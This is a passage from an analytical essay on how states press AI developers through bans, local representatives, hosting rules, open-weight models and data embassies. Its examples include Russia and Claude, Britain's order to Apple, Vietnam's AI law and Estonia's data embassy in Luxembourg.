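The threat of a ban gave Russia little power over American developers, which did not officially offer their chatbots there. In October 2026, Ivan Kopylov of the Russian AI company MWS AI said that OpenAI and Anthropic already prohibited access from Russia and China but did not always enforce the restriction carefully (Верпета, 2026, *В MWS AI допустили полную блокировку россиян в ChatGPT и Claude*).

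A month later, Anthropic tightened its rules to bar employees of companies registered in Russia from using Claude even when they are abroad, according to Charter'97's *Nearly 90% Of Russians Have No Access To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kopylov estimated that the restrictions might have affected up to 90% of Claude's Russian users. The figure is rough because he based it on social media posts, market participants and a survey of paying subscribers, and his company gains when Russians look for alternatives.

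In June Russia gave up a power to ban services like Claude, and by the end of November Anthropic itself was shutting out many of Claude's Russian users. In the bargaining argument, V was close to zero for Anthropic, so Russia had almost nothing to threaten it with. The draft would have burdened Russian companies most, and the government gave way to them rather than to any foreign developer.

### Pressure without a hosting rule

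Britain's secret order to Apple in early 2025 shows how much a state can get without local servers. No British law required Apple to host iCloud in the country, but the order relied on a surveillance law that can cover companies serving British users from abroad. Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection from new British users and challenged the order before the tribunal that hears complaints about British surveillance. In April, the tribunal refused to keep the existence of the case secret.

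The American government then took Apple's side. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a back door that could have exposed Americans' data. But the Financial Times reported in October that Britain had issued a new notice in September, covering only British users' backups.

Apple withdrew the feature rather than build the access that Britain reportedly wanted or leave the country. But this meant Apple kept the keys to new British users' backups, and Britain can order American companies to hand over readable data under its CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. The two inequalities leave out both the option of withdrawing a feature and the influence of the home state. An AI developer would have less to withdraw, because its servers normally process every prompt in readable form.

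Vietnam is putting pressure on foreign AI developers by requiring some of them to have a local presence. Its AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires foreign suppliers of high-risk AI systems to have a contact point in the country, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. If a system needs mandatory certification, its supplier may also have to open an office or appoint an authorized representative there.

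In February the science ministry consulted on a draft decree that went further by requiring local operations, but the prime minister signed a version without that requirement on 30 April, as Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* records. The duty in the law itself remains.

It is unclear whether this duty covers ordinary chatbots. DIGITIMES's *Vietnam issues AI regulations* reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic must appoint representatives by March 2027, but Tilleke & Gibbins notes that the decree's scope is uncertain for services supplied from abroad. The government has also published a list of 46 high-risk systems (Vietnam Briefing, *Vietnam Identifies 46 High-Risk AI Systems Under New AI Law*, 2026). A developer's duties may depend on whether customers use its model in one of these systems.

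A representative gives officials someone to summon, question and perhaps fine. The pressure this puts on the developer depends on who the representative is. Threatening to jail an employee, as Russia did, is much more serious than sending letters to a hired law firm. Neither gives the state the developer's logs or weights.

### Whether hosting is the decisive factor

An earlier Vietnamese case is good evidence that local servers do give states leverage. In April 2020 Reuters reported, citing two people at Facebook, that state-owned telecom companies had taken Facebook's servers in Vietnam offline for about seven weeks. The service became extremely slow there until Facebook agreed to censor many more posts that the government considered "anti-state". The servers were there to speed up the service, and the authorities did not need to read anything on them.

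In other cases, local servers had little effect on the outcome. Russia got the voting app removed without them, and Britain got Apple to withdraw its encryption setting. Storing payment records in India did not give the state control of the card networks.

In the table, compliance is more closely associated with local staff than with local servers. LinkedIn and DeepSeek had no staff in the countries whose demands they refused, while Apple, the card networks and TikTok, which complied, had many. This does not prove that staff caused the compliance, because companies hire where they earn the most and so have the most to lose. Google also moved its search engine out of China even though it had hundreds of employees there.

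Where a model is hosted matters most once bargaining fails, because a state that could only block a model run abroad may be able to take over one run locally. Local hosting therefore raises R, so a developer that expects a dispute has reason to refuse it from the start.

### Open-weight models make bargaining unnecessary

A state that can download a suitable model does not need the developer's agreement to run or retrain it. OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia, yet its open-weight model GPT-OSS processed 7.5% of the tokens on Yandex AI Studio in early 2026. OpenAI cannot suspend those users or see what they ask.

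There are many such models to choose from. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Many were probably small experiments, so the number is better evidence of how easily people can adapt Qwen than of how many useful alternatives exist.

Russia is short of the hardware needed to run the models. bne IntelliNews puts the capacity of all Russia's data centers at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as a single AI campus near Memphis. It also cites Novaya Gazeta's estimate that unofficial imports of servers with advanced chips fell from thousands in 2024 to dozens in 2026. A ministry could therefore have complete control of its model but too little hardware to offer it to many people.

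The state also depends on others for better models. If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, Russian companies could keep using the versions they had, but they would have to improve them alone and could gradually fall behind.

A closed-model developer that refuses to host locally still protects its weights. Its refusal does less to prevent surveillance or censorship, because the state can use an open model for many of the same tasks. The availability of open models is also a reason for the developer not to give up much control merely to keep a government from choosing a rival.

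### What cross-country studies have measured

Counts of localization rules differ because researchers count different things. The OECD counted 96 measures in 40 countries that explicitly require data to be stored or processed domestically. In a 2021 study for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Nigel Cory and Luke Dascoli counted 144 measures in 62 countries, up from 67 in 35 countries four years earlier. They also included rules that make transfers so difficult that companies have to keep data in the country. In both counts, a narrow rule on company accounts and a broad one on personal data are each one measure, so neither total shows how strict a country's rules are.

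Cory and Dascoli also estimated that a one-point rise on their scale of data restrictions was associated with 7% less trade and 2.9% lower productivity over five years. They did not measure government access or censorship. Their think tank generally favours free data flows and has technology companies among its funders.

In 2020, Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, used country examples to argue that data localization can expose people to surveillance. The examples show how this can happen but not how often. Simply comparing countries would not settle the question either, because governments that already censor and monitor their citizens may be more likely to pass localization laws.

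No published cross-country study appears to have isolated the effect of localization on government access or censorship. A good study would follow the same companies before and after they moved data, and compare the change with that in countries where the rules stayed the same. Apple's iCloud reports for China allow a rough version of this comparison. Disclosures of content rose steeply, but only several years after the move.

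Better statistics would solve only part of the problem, because company reports leave out secret orders, and Cory points out that nothing in Chinese law would reveal when the state accesses data. These gaps probably make localization look safer than it is in the countries where state access is most secret.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a facility whose host state agrees that another state's law will apply to the data stored there. This could in theory allow local hosting without giving the host state power over everything on the servers.

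In the best-known example, Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in a data center in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty, so that its government can keep functioning after an attack or invasion. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the protected area without Estonia's permission. The treaty protects a government's own records and was not written for a private company's AI model.

Bahrain's 2018 law is closer to commercial use. It lets the country apply foreign law to data that customers from approved countries store in Bahraini data centers. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a broader scheme, the draft Global AI Hub Law. One type of hub would belong to a foreign government, another would house an operator under an agreement with that government, and a third would let a local provider serve foreign customers under their own country's law.

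Schemes that let foreign law govern data in local data centers suit a host that wants to attract foreign customers. Suppose an American developer runs its model in Bahrain for hospitals in India. Bahrain has little interest in the patients' records, so it gives up little by promising to leave them under Indian law. India would have far less reason to let American law govern a data center in Mumbai that holds Indians' prompts, because one aim of its localization rules is to give Indian authorities access to such data.

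A data embassy under American law would not protect the host country from a cut-off either. An order like the one in June 2026 would still bind the developer, and the host might have promised not to interfere with the machines. To guard against this, the agreement would need to guarantee a notice period or a copy of the model that the home state could not withdraw.

The host's parliament can repeal an ordinary law, but a treaty is harder to break quietly. If the host breaks it, the other state can protest, seek arbitration or retaliate, but it has no police in the host's territory to enforce the treaty. In May 1980 the International Court of Justice ordered Iran to release the hostages from the American embassy in Tehran, but Iran held them for eight more months. A developer would have even less power, since it would normally need its home government to bring a claim under the treaty.

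A host state's promise not to search servers is more reliable when the state would lose something by breaking it. Bahrain would lose other cloud customers if it searched one customer's servers, and a state with its own data embassy abroad would risk losing that embassy's protection. Technical safeguards help against a raid, but a host with good reason to keep its promise is less likely to attempt one.
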